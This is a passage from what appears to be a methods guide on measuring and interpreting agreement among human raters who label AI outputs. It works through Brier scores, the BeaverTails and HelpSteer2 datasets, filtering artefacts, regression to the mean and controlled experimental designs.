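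This explanation is convincing for the boundary but doesn't account for all of the mismatch. The published agreement rates imply that one new annotator called 15 of the 30 pairs irrelevant and the other called 14. None of the pairs is irrelevant in the reference, by design, and this alone forces kappa to zero on the related-or-irrelevant question. Among the pairs they accepted as related, the annotators chose the same direction of change as the reference for 5 of 15 and 4 of 16, which is about what picking at random from the four directions would give.

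The reference labels for direction may also have been poor, or the training may not have taught that distinction. The distinction is hard to make. When the two earlier coders both judged that a directive continued, broadened or narrowed a policy, they agreed on which in only 7 of 20 cases. Thirty deliberately difficult pairs cannot show which explanation is right. The scores also come from after the training, so they do not show how much of the convergence it caused. The material was government text, not AI output.

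A developer who sees the same pattern should send the disputed items to an adjudicator who doesn't know which label is the reference. If the adjudicator mostly agrees with the raters, the reference labels need correcting.

### Confidence calibration and the Brier score

Raters can also be equally accurate but differ in how well they know when they might be wrong. A perfectly calibrated judge is right X% of the time when stating X% confidence, as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), an early experiment with human judges, defines it. To check this, a researcher groups a rater's judgements by stated confidence and calculates the share that were right in each group. The result is a reliability table. Here is one for three imaginary raters who each made 200 judgements and were right on 150:

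| Rater | Stated confidence | Judgements | Share right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 200 | 75% | 0.1875 |
| B | 95% | 200 | 75% | 0.2275 |
| C | 95% | 100 | 95% | 0.1475 (all 200) |
| C | 55% | 100 | 55% | |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

For judgement i, fᵢ is the stated probability of being right, and oᵢ is 1 if the rater was right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. Rater A's score is 0.75 × (0.75 − 1)² + 0.25 × (0.75 − 0)² = 0.1875. Rater B's score is 0.75 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.25 × (0.95 − 0)² = 0.2275. Someone who always states 50% scores 0.25, however often they are right.

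For a rater who always states confidence f and is right a share p of the time, the formula simplifies to p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The first term depends only on accuracy, and the second is the penalty for miscalibration. Rater B's penalty is (0.95 − 0.75)² = 0.04, which is the difference between B's score and A's. The score is lowest when f equals p, so raters get the best score by stating their honest belief. Rater C scores better than A, although both are perfectly calibrated, because C can tell doubtful judgements from safe ones.

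A fall in the Brier score can come from better accuracy, better calibration or a better sense of which items are doubtful, so researchers should publish accuracy and the reliability table with it. Accuracy and the Brier score can also rank people or systems differently. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 AI models, the most accurate model was right on 82.7% of questions but did not have the best Brier score. The one human tester was right on 70.5% and had a Brier score of 0.105, close to the 0.103 of the model that *ConfidenceBench* calls best calibrated.

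The 2023 experiment instead used expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. This metric measures only calibration, so it is 0 for both A and C and does not reflect C's advantage.

Researchers should also score each rater separately, since an overconfident rater and an underconfident one can cancel out in pooled results. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared accuracy, confidence and Brier scores for each of 21 human judges. These judges were chosen partly for their agreement with one another, so unselected raters could well vary more.

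### Asking for confidence

Raters should state their confidence right after each judgement, before they see anyone else's answer. The question must be about the chance of being right, such as "How likely is it that your answer is correct?", on a scale from 50% to 100% when there are two options. Asking how much better one response is doesn't measure confidence, because a rater can be certain that one response is slightly better.

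*Learning with Confidence* (2024) describes four ways people misjudge probabilities. Their estimates can be too high, too low, too extreme or too moderate. Separate reliability tables for passes and fails help distinguish these errors. A rater who overestimates the chance that any response is acceptable is overconfident about passes and underconfident about fails, whereas a rater whose probabilities are too extreme is overconfident about both.

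*An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) asked 480 annotators to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible label of an image, which spared them from making arbitrary numerical guesses. However, "unsure" is not a probability, so these answers can't produce a Brier score without further assumptions. The researchers also left examples of correctly expressed uncertainty out of the instructions to avoid steering people. The same precaution matters in a training study, because if only the trained arm sees examples of when to state 90%, its raters may copy the number without getting better at judging when they are right.

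### How training could raise confidence alone

Calibration sessions ask raters to explain their choices to one another, which may make them more confident in those choices. Gonzalez, summarizing three studies he published with Heath in 1995, reports that interacting with others made people more overconfident. The best-fitting explanation was that having to justify a choice makes people more confident in it. Koriat (2012), in *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, argues that confidence tracks how widely people share an answer, not whether the answer is right. A session that spreads a wrong rule could therefore make raters more confident in wrong answers. If rater A above gave the same answers after a session but stated 95% confidence every time, A's Brier score would worsen from 0.1875 to 0.2275.

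Other raters' answers are a poor standard for judging confidence. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) adjusted each annotator's confidence according to how often other annotators agreed with them at that level of confidence. Under this method, annotators who all confidently made the same mistake would count as well calibrated.

These psychology studies did not involve raters of AI outputs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) provides somewhat closer evidence, because it had people judge claims before and after reading AI arguments. The judges' Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 when two AI systems debated a claim, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 when a single AI consultant argued its case. A score of 0.335 is worse than stating 50% every time. Reading arguments isn't rater training, but the result shows that help with a judgement can badly damage calibration.

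### Whether high-agreement labels train better systems

A developer may care less about any of these measures than about the system trained on the labels. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, AAAI 2024) tested whether labels with high agreement train a better policy, the program that controls an agent's behaviour. The agent was a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Fifty people compared each pair of video clips and chose the first, the second, "equal" or "cannot tell". The researchers then trained a reward model on the majority answers.

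After the first round of 200 pairs, the researchers trained separate policies on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 chosen at random. They scored each policy against one trained directly on the task's hand-written reward, so 1.0 means equal performance:

| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
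| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

High-agreement pairs did better than low-agreement pairs on every task, so agreement had some value. But random pairs did better than high-agreement pairs for standing and walking, and the difference for running was within one standard deviation. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that selecting for high agreement does not meaningfully improve the policy.

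Fleiss' kappa rose from about 0.1 to 0.45 over ten rounds of feedback. Policies trained on human labels did better at first than policies trained on labels computed from the hand-written reward, but fell behind after the last round. For standing, they scored 0.61 over the rest of training, compared with 0.96 for the policies trained on computed labels. This does not show that agreement did harm, because the clips changed as the walker improved.

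The experiment is limited evidence about training raters because it selected items and did not change the raters. Items on which people readily agree may simply teach the reward model less. The experiment also used a simulated walker, and the selection test covered only one round. The high and low sets shared 27 pairs because the researchers had discarded 27 of the original 200 as impossible to label. In a direct test, trained and untrained raters would label the same pairs, and researchers would then train a separate system on each group's labels.

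### When agreement is useful and when disagreement is legitimate

Agreement is still worth measuring when raters have to apply one written standard. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) makes the usual argument that consistent agreement suggests annotators understand the guidelines in the same way and will keep applying them consistently. Consistency can also be a goal in itself, as when moderating posts under a published policy. Agreement is also easy to measure because it needs no reference labels. But raters can all misread the standard in the same way, so a developer still needs some labels from the people responsible for it.

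Agreement seems to be a better guide to accuracy when the rubric covers checkable facts. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five AI judges and three people rated the same material. On factual questions about culture, agreement between the AI judges and the people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, compared with 58% and 66% on two subjective rubrics. Human raters may not follow the same pattern.

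When a developer wants raters' own views, a rise in agreement can mean that the data has become worse. Suppose 40% of a chatbot's intended users would find a joke offensive. A representative group of raters splits 60 to 40, and two of them chosen at random agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. After training, only 5% call the joke offensive. Agreement has risen to about 90%, but the developer's estimate of how many users would take offence has fallen from 40% to 5%. The right test here is how closely the raters' spread of answers matches that of a fresh, untrained sample of the intended users. Many items mix facts with opinions, so researchers can score accuracy on the factual questions and compare the spread of answers on the rest.

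Repeat ratings also help distinguish lasting differences of opinion from inconsistency. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) presents a statistical framework that splits variation in labels into the difficulty of items, stable differences between annotators, and interactions between annotators and items. In its case study, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, disagreement came largely from stable tendencies of particular annotators and consistent patterns among them. Training could raise agreement by making such raters more consistent with themselves, which would improve the data. It could also raise agreement by removing the stable differences, but the developer would then lose the views it set out to collect.

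## What a before-and-after comparison can and cannot credit

Developers often judge a change to the rating process by comparing ratings from before and after it. This requires no second group of raters, but any other difference between the two periods that affects agreement is counted as an effect of the change. The papers on two datasets, BeaverTails and HelpSteer2, both report large rises in agreement and describe what changed in enough detail to check what else could explain the rises. Their figures date from 2023 and 2024 and don't show current agreement rates, but later projects have also made several changes at once.

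### BeaverTails: one new rubric and much else

*BEAVERTAILS* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes how a team at Peking University built a dataset for training chatbots to be safe. Raters read a provocative question and a chatbot's reply, and judged whether the exchange was safe. They also ranked several replies to the same question, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The labelling firm AIJet picked about 70 raters from roughly 200 candidates, using a test that required them to match the researchers' answers at least 90% of the time.

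For the first two weeks, raters did all of this in a single step, and the researchers rejected every batch. They disagreed about what makes a reply to a harmful question harmless, including whether a factual error makes a reply harmful and how a chatbot should handle subjects like gun control. The researchers then split the task. Raters first checked each exchange against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and animal abuse, and called it safe only if none applied. In a separate stage, they ranked replies that already had safety labels. Over two months, agreement with the researchers rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Ji and colleagues call the two-stage task a significant factor and credit it with an increase of about 15%.

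That could mean 15 percentage points, or 15% of the earlier rate, which would be about 10 points. The whole rise was between 18 and 32 points, so even the larger figure leaves 3 to 17 points for everything else. The 15% is itself a before-and-after figure, from a time when the raters were still new to the job and several other things were going on:

- AIJet trained the raters and took their questions to the researchers almost daily.
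- After the early rejections, AIJet asked for several face-to-face meetings with the researchers.
- AIJet's own reviewers checked every pair before the researchers saw a batch.
- The researchers inspected at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels.

The reviewers were there from the start, but two weeks of rejections gave them a strong reason to become stricter. Because the researchers sampled batches after the reviewers had checked them, their agreement figure measures the combined work of raters and reviewers. Suppose raters match the researchers on 65% of items. If reviewers start to correct 70% of the mismatches, agreement in the delivered batches rises to 65 + 0.7 × 35 = 89.5%, even though the raters judge as they did before.

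The figure also seems to cover only part of the work. In the larger release of the dataset, raters agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, but on only 62.39% of helpfulness comparisons and 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons. If two raters each match the researchers 90% of the time, both match them at least 80% of the time, so they must agree with each other at least that often. Agreement on the comparisons is well below 80%, so the 88–92% probably describes safety labels. For those labels, 90% accuracy and independent errors would produce 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% agreement, close to the observed 81.68%.

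The new rubric probably still helped, because it settled the questions that raters and researchers had been arguing about. For example, the instructions included a wildly wrong answer about the events of January 6, 2021, and told raters to call it safe because the error did not bear on safety, law or morality. But the published history can't establish how much of the rise in agreement came from such rulings and how much from practice, meetings or stricter reviewers.

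### HelpSteer2: better judgements and fewer of them

In *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a team at NVIDIA had about 1,000 raters score chatbot responses from 0 to 4 on five qualities. The team measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa in the initial collection, after a series of improvements, and again after removing disputed items. The last two columns below show the gain in agreement from that removal and each quality's correlation with helpfulness in the finished dataset.

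| Quality | Initial | After improvements | After final removal | Gain from removal | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 0.085 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.078 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.041 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.011 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

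In the final step, the researchers dropped a prompt if raters' helpfulness scores for either response differed by more than 2 points, which removed about 10% of the samples. Nobody rated anything again, so the rise in agreement on helpfulness from 0.706 to 0.791 came from filtering, not better judgement. The results for the other qualities support this explanation. The researchers filtered on helpfulness alone, and agreement rose most on the qualities whose scores follow helpfulness closely, while it hardly changed for complexity and verbosity.

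Removing a tenth of the samples can have such a large effect because quadratic weights count a gap of 3 points nine times as heavily as a gap of 1. A kappa of 0.706 means that observed disagreement is 29.4% of what chance would produce, and 0.791 means 20.9%, so dropping the worst tenth cut relative disagreement by almost 30%.

The earlier and larger rise, from 0.465 to 0.706, combines the effect of filtering ratings with any change in how people judged. NVIDIA and its vendor, Scale AI, clarified the rubric for awkward cases, such as how to score helpfulness when the prompt's instructions are unclear, but they also changed which ratings counted. Three raters scored each response, and if their helpfulness scores differed by more than 2 points, two more raters scored it. The team kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Responses had 3.41 raters on average, so about a fifth must have gone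 to five raters. Scale AI also removed ratings by people it considered untrustworthy or who consistently disagreed with others. Over the whole project, NVIDIA and Scale AI excluded about half of all ratings.

No published figure separates the effect of the clearer rubric from that of these exclusions. The researchers could largely separate them by computing kappa on the first three ratings of every response in each period, including ratings they later discarded. Any rise in kappa that remained could not come from discarding ratings.

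### How coin tosses reach perfect agreement

Keeping only the three closest ratings can produce perfect agreement even when raters answer at random. Suppose five raters each toss a coin to decide whether a response passes or fails. Any two of them agree half the time, but at least three of the five must give the same answer, so keeping the three closest ratings gives 100% agreement on every item. The result is the same if three raters go first and two more join only when the first three are split.

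Correcting for chance doesn't help. The surviving labels are still about half passes and half fails, so the expected agreement in the kappa formula is still 0.5. Observed agreement is 1, so kappa is (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 1, even though accuracy is still 50%.

With competent raters, the same rule works like a majority vote and can produce good labels. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and err independently, 94% of the surviving labels are correct, but the raters are no more accurate than before.

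Dropping disputed items, by contrast, leaves a set on which people agree more readily. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) kept pairs of corrected sentences only if three AI judges all preferred the same sentence. Four people who had played no part in the selection then judged 50 kept pairs and 50 discarded ones, and they agreed with one another more often on the kept pairs. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) describes a similar effect in a dataset where one of three annotators had left most items unlabelled. Restricting the comparison to the items this annotator did label raised agreement between the other two from 0.38 to 0.49, on a score that runs from 0 to 1.

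Some published agreement figures come from filtered data. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) cites a text-annotation project by Nehyba and Štefánik, in which kappas between pairs of annotators initially ranged from 0.10 to 0.51. The researchers kept only sentences with a majority label and had their two most consistent annotators settle the remaining disagreements. They reported final kappas of 0.35 to 0.67.

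*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) notes that excluding hard items is a known strategy for handling disagreement. It can be reasonable when a developer only needs clean training data. A reader can detect its effect on a reported improvement by comparing the number of ratings collected with the number used to calculate each agreement figure. If the share used falls while agreement rises, some of the rise is probably due to the exclusions.

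### Changes in the items

Agreement can also rise because raters get easier work. Suppose they agree on 85% of easy items and 65% of hard ones. If a batch is half easy and half hard, they agree on 75% overall. If the next batch is 80% easy, they agree on 81% (0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 65%). A researcher can detect this by checking agreement within each group of items, which hasn't changed here, and can correct for it by weighting the groups the same way in both periods. Weights of 50% easy and 50% hard, for example, give 75% both times.

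The researcher should sort items by difficulty without using the answers of the raters being studied. Otherwise "easy" may mean only that the raters agreed, and an improvement in agreement would move items from the "hard" group to the "easy" group.

Differences between kinds of items can be much larger than in this example. In *From Variance to Invariance* (2026), annotators labelled news articles according to whether they concerned inflation. They agreed unanimously on 77% of the articles that most of them considered unrelated to inflation, but on only about 20% of those that most considered related. At those rates, raising the share of unrelated articles from 50% to 80% would raise unanimous agreement from about 49% to 66%. (The study grouped articles by the annotators' own majority label, so this is only an approximate guide to how the articles themselves differ.)

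A new response model can have the same effect. For BeaverTails, Ji and colleagues had people, GPT-4 and a moderation model judge the safety of 140 replies from each of four chatbots. These evaluators disagreed less about replies from the two safer chatbots. So if a developer replaces an unsafe model with a safer one mid-project, agreement on safety will tend to rise even if the raters don't change. When raters choose between two responses, however, agreement may fall as models improve, because two good responses can be harder to tell apart.

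For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues sampled evenly from about 1,000 topics across their deliveries to the vendor. This guards against a drift towards easier topics, but not against a change in which models wrote the responses. If a new model caused the rise in agreement, the rise will disappear when the researcher compares only responses from models that appear in both periods.

### Changes in the raters

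Raters may improve with practice, but perhaps only if they get feedback. *Human biases in body measurement estimation* (2020) asked crowdworkers to guess people's height and weight from photographs. Only those who learned the true answer after each guess became more accurate over time. Rating an AI response is a different task, but raters in projects like BeaverTails get plenty of feedback, so practice is a serious alternative to the new rubric as an explanation for any improvement there.

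If practice caused the rise in agreement, agreement will have been rising before the rubric changed, and raters who join afterwards will start with low agreement even though they use the new rubric from their first day. A researcher can check for this by plotting agreement against the number of items each rater has completed instead of the date.

Turnover can change agreement more suddenly. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), three experienced annotators judging whether texts were stigmatizing agreed with one another on 62% of items. In the next round, with a new annotator on the team, agreement fell to 39%. The newcomer labeled 66.7% of items as stigmatizing, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two who had stayed, and had an AC1 of only about 0.1 with either of them. If such a rater left just after a training session, agreement would jump and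 the training would appear to have worked.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) also found that agreement depended on who was working. Its annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion, and their alpha ranged from 0.218 to 0.753 across batches under the same guidelines. Alpha varied mainly because of who was on the team, not what was in the batches. When turnover explains a rise in agreement, pairs of raters who worked in both periods will agree about as often as they did before.

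### Regression to the mean after a bad batch

When agreement is too low, developers usually retrain their annotators or refine the guidelines, according to *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026). But a batch can score badly partly through bad luck, and the next batch is unlikely to be as unlucky, so agreement tends to recover whatever the developer does. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

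Its expected size depends on how strongly one batch's score predicts the next. If the long-run average is m, the correlation between successive batches is r, and a batch scores x, the expected score of the next batch is

m + r(x − m)

if the relationship is linear and nothing else changes. Suppose average agreement is 75%, the correlation is 0.4, and one batch scores 60%. The next should score 75 + 0.4 × (60 − 75) = 69%. A training session held between the two would appear to raise agreement by 9 points even if it had no effect.

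Ratings are usually noisy enough for this to happen. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (2025) had 39 crowdworkers rate some items twice on an 11-point scale. About half of them changed their answers by 1 to 2 points on average. Small batches average out less of this noise than large ones, so they are more likely to produce a false alarm.

Individual raters' scores also regress toward the mean. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), seven trainee clinicians assessed chatbot replies to people seeking mental-health support. They coded about 400 items, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then coded 400 items from different conversations. Three experts had coded the same material to provide reference labels.

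| Reviewer | Match with experts before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 81.2% | 82.8% | +1.6 |
| R2 | 76.6% | 80.2% | +3.6 |
| R3 | 72.7% | 78.7% | +6.0 |
| R4 | 75.6% | 76.4% | +0.8 |
| R5 | 70.8% | 78.6% | +7.8 |
| R6 | 68.3% | 76.1% | +7.8 |
| R7 (later excluded) | 69.9% | 69.0% | −0.9 |

Badawi and colleagues conclude from the rise among the six retained reviewers that the calibration round worked, and suggest that R5 and R6 gained most because they responded to the feedback. Among those six, reviewers with lower first scores tended to gain more (correlation −0.86). Regression to the mean would produce this pattern, but so would a workshop that helped the weakest reviewers most because they had more to learn. With about 400 items per round, sampling error alone gives each reviewer's change a standard error of roughly 3 points. The true error is probably larger because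 each round's items came from only ten conversation turns.

Regression to the mean does not explain the average rise, because the researchers did not choose the seven reviewers for their low scores in the first round. The average rise was 3.8 points for all seven and 4.6 points without R7, so excluding R7 increased the apparent benefit by about a fifth. The workshop may have caused the 3.8-point rise, but the second set may have been easier, or the reviewers may have improved through practice in the first round.

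The usual sign of regression to the mean is that the score just before the change is unusually low compared with earlier scores. If agreement also recovered after earlier bad batches that led to no action, the latest recovery is weak evidence that the training worked. A developer can avoid most of the problem by collecting a fresh batch after deciding to intervene and using it as the baseline. In BeaverTails, regression is a weaker explanation because agreement was poor for the first two weeks, not just in one batch.

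### Working to a threshold

When pay or continued work depends on agreement, raters may learn to pass the check without judging any better, for example by avoiding unusual answers or guessing what the checker wants. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found that crowdworkers who returned to a fact-checking task mostly did as well as newcomers or better, but raised the possibility that the returning workers had concentrated on passing the quality checks to get paid.

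A pass mark can also let bad batches through by luck. Suppose raters match the researchers on 85% of the items in a batch, and the researchers inspect 100 items and require at least 90 matches. The batch will pass about 10% of the time. If the vendor can resubmit it unchanged and have a new sample inspected, the chance of passing within three tries is about 27%. The samples from accepted batches will then show a higher match rate than the batches as a whole.

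BeaverTails' final range of 88–92% spans its 90% threshold, as one would expect if the vendor improved its batches only until they were good enough to accept. The improvement may still be real. Ji and colleagues deliberately avoided asking for 100%, partly because doing so might introduce the researchers' own biases. To test whether people are working just to pass the check, a researcher can hide reference items among ordinary work and keep the results out of decisions about pay or acceptance. If the official score rises but the score on the hidden items does not, that suggests that they are doing so.

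### What the comparison can support

A before-and-after difference can still be useful as a description. By the end of the BeaverTails project, the researchers agreed with about 90% of the labels they inspected. That figure matters more to someone deciding whether to use the data than to a developer deciding whether to copy the 14 categories.

If a researcher holds items, raters and time trends fixed, or models them adequately, the comparison can also estimate the total effect of all the changes introduced together. This effect is agreement with the changes minus what agreement would have been without them. That estimate may be enough for a developer who plans to introduce all the same changes elsewhere.

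The comparison still can't show how much each part contributed to that effect. Suppose a new rubric and daily meetings begin on the same Monday, and agreement rises by 10 points. Every batch had both changes or neither, so the data would look the same whether the rubric raised agreement by 10 points and the meetings did nothing, or the rubric raised it by 14 and the meetings lowered it by 4. More batches of the same kind would not help. Separating the two effects requires some raters to work with one change but not the other, as in a factorial design.

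The same difficulty arises in small, careful projects. Jin, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Shedding New Light on the Language of the Dark Web*, had ten annotators sort web pages into ten categories. Over three different sets of 50 pages, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.67 to 0.72 to 0.88. After each set, the annotators discussed their disagreements and the researchers revised the guidelines. Jin and colleagues conclude that the training sessions helped the annotators reach a common view. The sessions may have helped, but discussion, new guidelines and practice always occurred together, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The last set may also have contained fewer pages that were hard to classify, which could matter a good deal with only 50.

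### Repairs short of a control group

The most useful way to improve a before-and-after comparison is to add an anchor set, a fixed set of items that raters judge in every period and never discuss or use in training. Changes in the items or response models then can't explain a change in agreement on the anchor set. The anchor items should look like ordinary work, and researchers should keep every rating of them, including those they would normally discard. Re-rating items that raters have already discussed is a poor substitute because the raters may remember what the group decided.

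Seeing an item twice can raise agreement even without a discussion. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), annotators revised their own or someone else's answers, and alpha rose on all three tasks. Revising another person's answer encourages agreement, so the rise overstates what an independent second look would do. One precaution is to divide the anchor set at random into halves A and B. Half the raters judge A before the change and B after it, and the others do the reverse, so that no rater sees an item twice and both halves are judged in both periods.

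To rule out turnover as the explanation for a change in agreement, the researcher calculates agreement only between raters who worked in both periods, and reports how many left. The result applies only to those who stayed, so it will overstate how well a new rubric would work for everyone if the raters who struggled with it were more likely to quit. Practice remains a possible explanation, because all the raters have more experience in the second period.

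Researchers can also look at judgements that the change should not have affected. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (Coyne, Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, 2025), two annotators, both co-authors, marked errors in learners' sentences. After the first batch, the researchers rewrote the guidelines on which words to highlight. Exact agreement on highlights rose from 18% to 52% in the next batch, while agreement on the type of error and two other judgements rose by only 4 to 8 points. Practice or an easier batch would probably have raised all four more evenly. The new highlighting rules are therefore a credible cause of most of the rise in agreement on highlights, although it also had the most room to improve. This reasoning resembles difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another.

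Staggering the change across teams gives stronger evidence. Suppose three teams do the same kind of work, and the developer introduces a new rubric to one in week 4, another in week 7 and the last in week 10. An easier batch or a new response model that reaches all three teams in week 4 should raise agreement in all of them at once. If each team improves when its own rubric changes, the rubric is a much better explanation. The developer should draw the order at random, because if the worst team goes first, regression to the mean will make the early results look good. Raters must also not share the new rules with teams that have yet to receive them.

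When everyone has to change on the same day, an interrupted time series can at least take account of an existing trend. The researcher measures agreement at regular intervals before and after the change and fits a model such as

A_t = b₀ + b₁t + b₂D_t + b₃(t − T)D_t + e_t

A_t is agreement in week t, and T is the first week with the change. D_t is 0 before week T and 1 from then on. b₁ is the slope before the change, b₂ is the immediate jump, b₃ is the change in slope from week T on, and e_t is the error term.

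Suppose agreement rises by one point a week, from 66% in week 1 to 73% in week 8. The developer changes the rubric at the start of week 9, and agreement keeps rising at the same rate, from 74% in week 9 to 81% in week 16. Average agreement is 69.5% before the change and 77.5% after it, so simply comparing the averages would attribute an 8-point gain to the rubric change. In the time-series model, both b₂ and b₃ are zero. If agreement had jumped to 78% in week 9 and then kept rising by one point a week, b₂ would be 4.

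This method works only if the earlier trend is a good guide to what would have happened without the change. A straight line often isn't, because new raters tend to improve quickly and then level off, and agreement can't exceed 100%. Projecting a steep early rise can therefore hide a real effect. The method also assumes that nothing else affecting agreement starts at the same time as the change, that the items, raters and way of measuring agreement stay comparable throughout, and that the developer didn't choose the date because of a bad week. Successive weeks tend to resemble each other, so confidence intervals will usually be too narrow unless the analysis allows for correlated errors.

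A before-and-after comparison also needs enough measurements before the change to establish a trend. BeaverTails used its original single-step task for only two weeks, which is too short to tell a trend from ordinary variation. The raters were also still learning the job during those weeks.

### Questions to ask of a reported improvement

- How many ratings did the researchers collect in each period, and how many are behind each agreement figure?
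- Did they measure raters' own first answers, or labels that a reviewer had already corrected?
- Did raters judge the same items in both periods? If not, how did the researchers compare difficulty, and did the same models write the responses?
- Who joined or left, and did agreement rise among those who stayed?
- Was agreement already rising before the change?
- Did an unusually bad batch prompt the change?
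- What else began at about the same time, including meetings, extra reviewers and new instructions?
- Did anyone's pay or contract depend on the figure?
- Did agreement rise just as much on judgements that the change should not have affected?
- Did accuracy improve against reference labels set by someone other than the trainer or the author of the new rubric?

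## Designing a controlled comparison

In a controlled comparison, some raters work with a change while others work without it during the same weeks. Practice, easier items and new response models then affect both groups, so they can't explain a difference between them. The steps have to be done in the right order because some mistakes can't be fixed later. For example, if the trainer chose who attended the training, no later analysis can fully correct for that choice.

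### What to estimate and whom to randomise

The researcher starts by writing down the estimand, the exact quantity the study will estimate. For a calibration session, it could be the difference in average pairwise agreement, measured on a fixed set of items four weeks later, between assigning every rater on the project to the session and assigning none. Setting the time in advance stops the researcher from reporting whichever week looked best. Raters who are assigned to the session but skip it still count in the trained arm, because they may be the least careful raters and dropping them from that arm only would bias the comparison. The estimand should also use raters' own first answers, not filtered or corrected labels.

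The next choice is the unit of assignment, meaning what the researcher allocates to each arm. For training, this is normally the rater. Assigning items wouldn't work, because raters can't forget their training for half of the items. With rubric changes, the same raters can sometimes use both rubrics. When raters share a coordinator, the whole team may be a better unit.

The researcher then fixes the anchor set and any reference labels before anyone knows who will be in which arm. Raters in both arms judge the anchor items in random order, mixed in with their ordinary work, and the trainer never sees these items.

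Every rater first judges half of the anchor set under the old process to provide a baseline. The researcher should collect these judgments before announcing the arms, since raters who know that training is coming may study for it or stop trying. To make the arms similar, the researcher can rank raters by baseline accuracy, pair them off from the top, and toss a coin to decide which rater in each pair gets the training.

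A computer should assign raters to groups at random, and whoever admits raters to the study should not know the next assignment. If a vendor's manager picks the participants instead, they may well choose the weakest raters, who seem to need training most, or the keenest, who would have improved anyway.

### Running the arms

The control arm has to work at the same time as the treated arm (a concurrent control). In *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020) describe testing whether highlighted passages help crowdworkers classify documents. At first they ran the versions of the task one after another. Between two runs of the same version, the time workers took per decision fell from 24 seconds to 14, even though the researchers counted only new workers. If the two runs had used different versions, the drop could easily have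 been mistaken for a large effect of the highlighting. One likely source of such differences is the time of day, because workers in different countries are online at different hours. Ramírez and colleagues recommend spreading runs over the day and over several weeks, with every version getting its share of each period. In a rating project, both arms should also get the same mix of items, response models, pay and deadlines.

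Each rater must judge the anchor items alone. If five raters copy a sixth, all six agree completely, but the researcher has learned only one person's opinion.

Raters will know whether they attended a training session, so the researcher can't blind them to it, but they don't need to know which items belong to the anchor set or what result the developer hopes for. Adjudicators should see the labels without any sign of which arm they came from. The analyst should receive files marked X and Y, write the analysis, and decide which ratings to exclude before learning which arm is which.

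Exclusion rules can favour an arm even when the analyst is blind. If the trained arm is larger and has learned a new standard, a rule that removes raters who often disagree with the overall majority will remove mostly control raters, however carefully they worked. Any such rule should compare raters only with others in their own arm.

### Treated, control and mixed pairs

Agreement, unlike accuracy, is a property of a pair of raters. Randomly assigning 20 raters to two arms of ten creates 190 pairs: 45 in which both raters had the training, 45 in which neither did, and 100 mixed pairs. Because assignment is random, the agreement rate among trained pairs estimates how often raters would agree if everyone had the training, and the rate among untrained pairs estimates how often they would agree if nobody had. The main comparison is between these two rates. The mixed pairs can show whether the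 training changed the standard that raters apply.

Suppose the anchor set contains 100 responses, of which 70 cite a source and 30 do not. Every rater has a 0.9 probability of passing a response that cites a source. For a response without a source, the probability is 0.8 for control raters and 0.1 for treated raters, because the training has taught them to fail such responses.

| Pairs | Agreement on the 70 with a source | Agreement on the 30 without | Overall |
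|---|---|---|---|
| 45 treated | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 45 control | 82% | 68% | 78% |
| 100 mixed | 82% | 26% | 65% |

Comparing the arms shows a gain of 4 points, but only the mixed pairs show that raters in the two arms now give opposite verdicts on most responses without a source. If the training had made raters more consistent without changing their standard, mixed pairs would have agreed roughly 80% of the time, midway between the two arms.

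For pass/fail labels, the algebra is the same as for raters' self-consistency. If a randomly chosen treated rater passes an item with probability p and a control rater with probability q, average agreement within the two arms exceeds mixed agreement by

(p − q)²

Averaged over items, the gap between within-arm and mixed agreement is therefore the mean squared difference between the arms' pass rates. In the example, it is 0.3 × (0.8 − 0.1)² = 0.147, or about 15 percentage points. The gap should be close to zero at baseline because raters are randomly assigned to arms.

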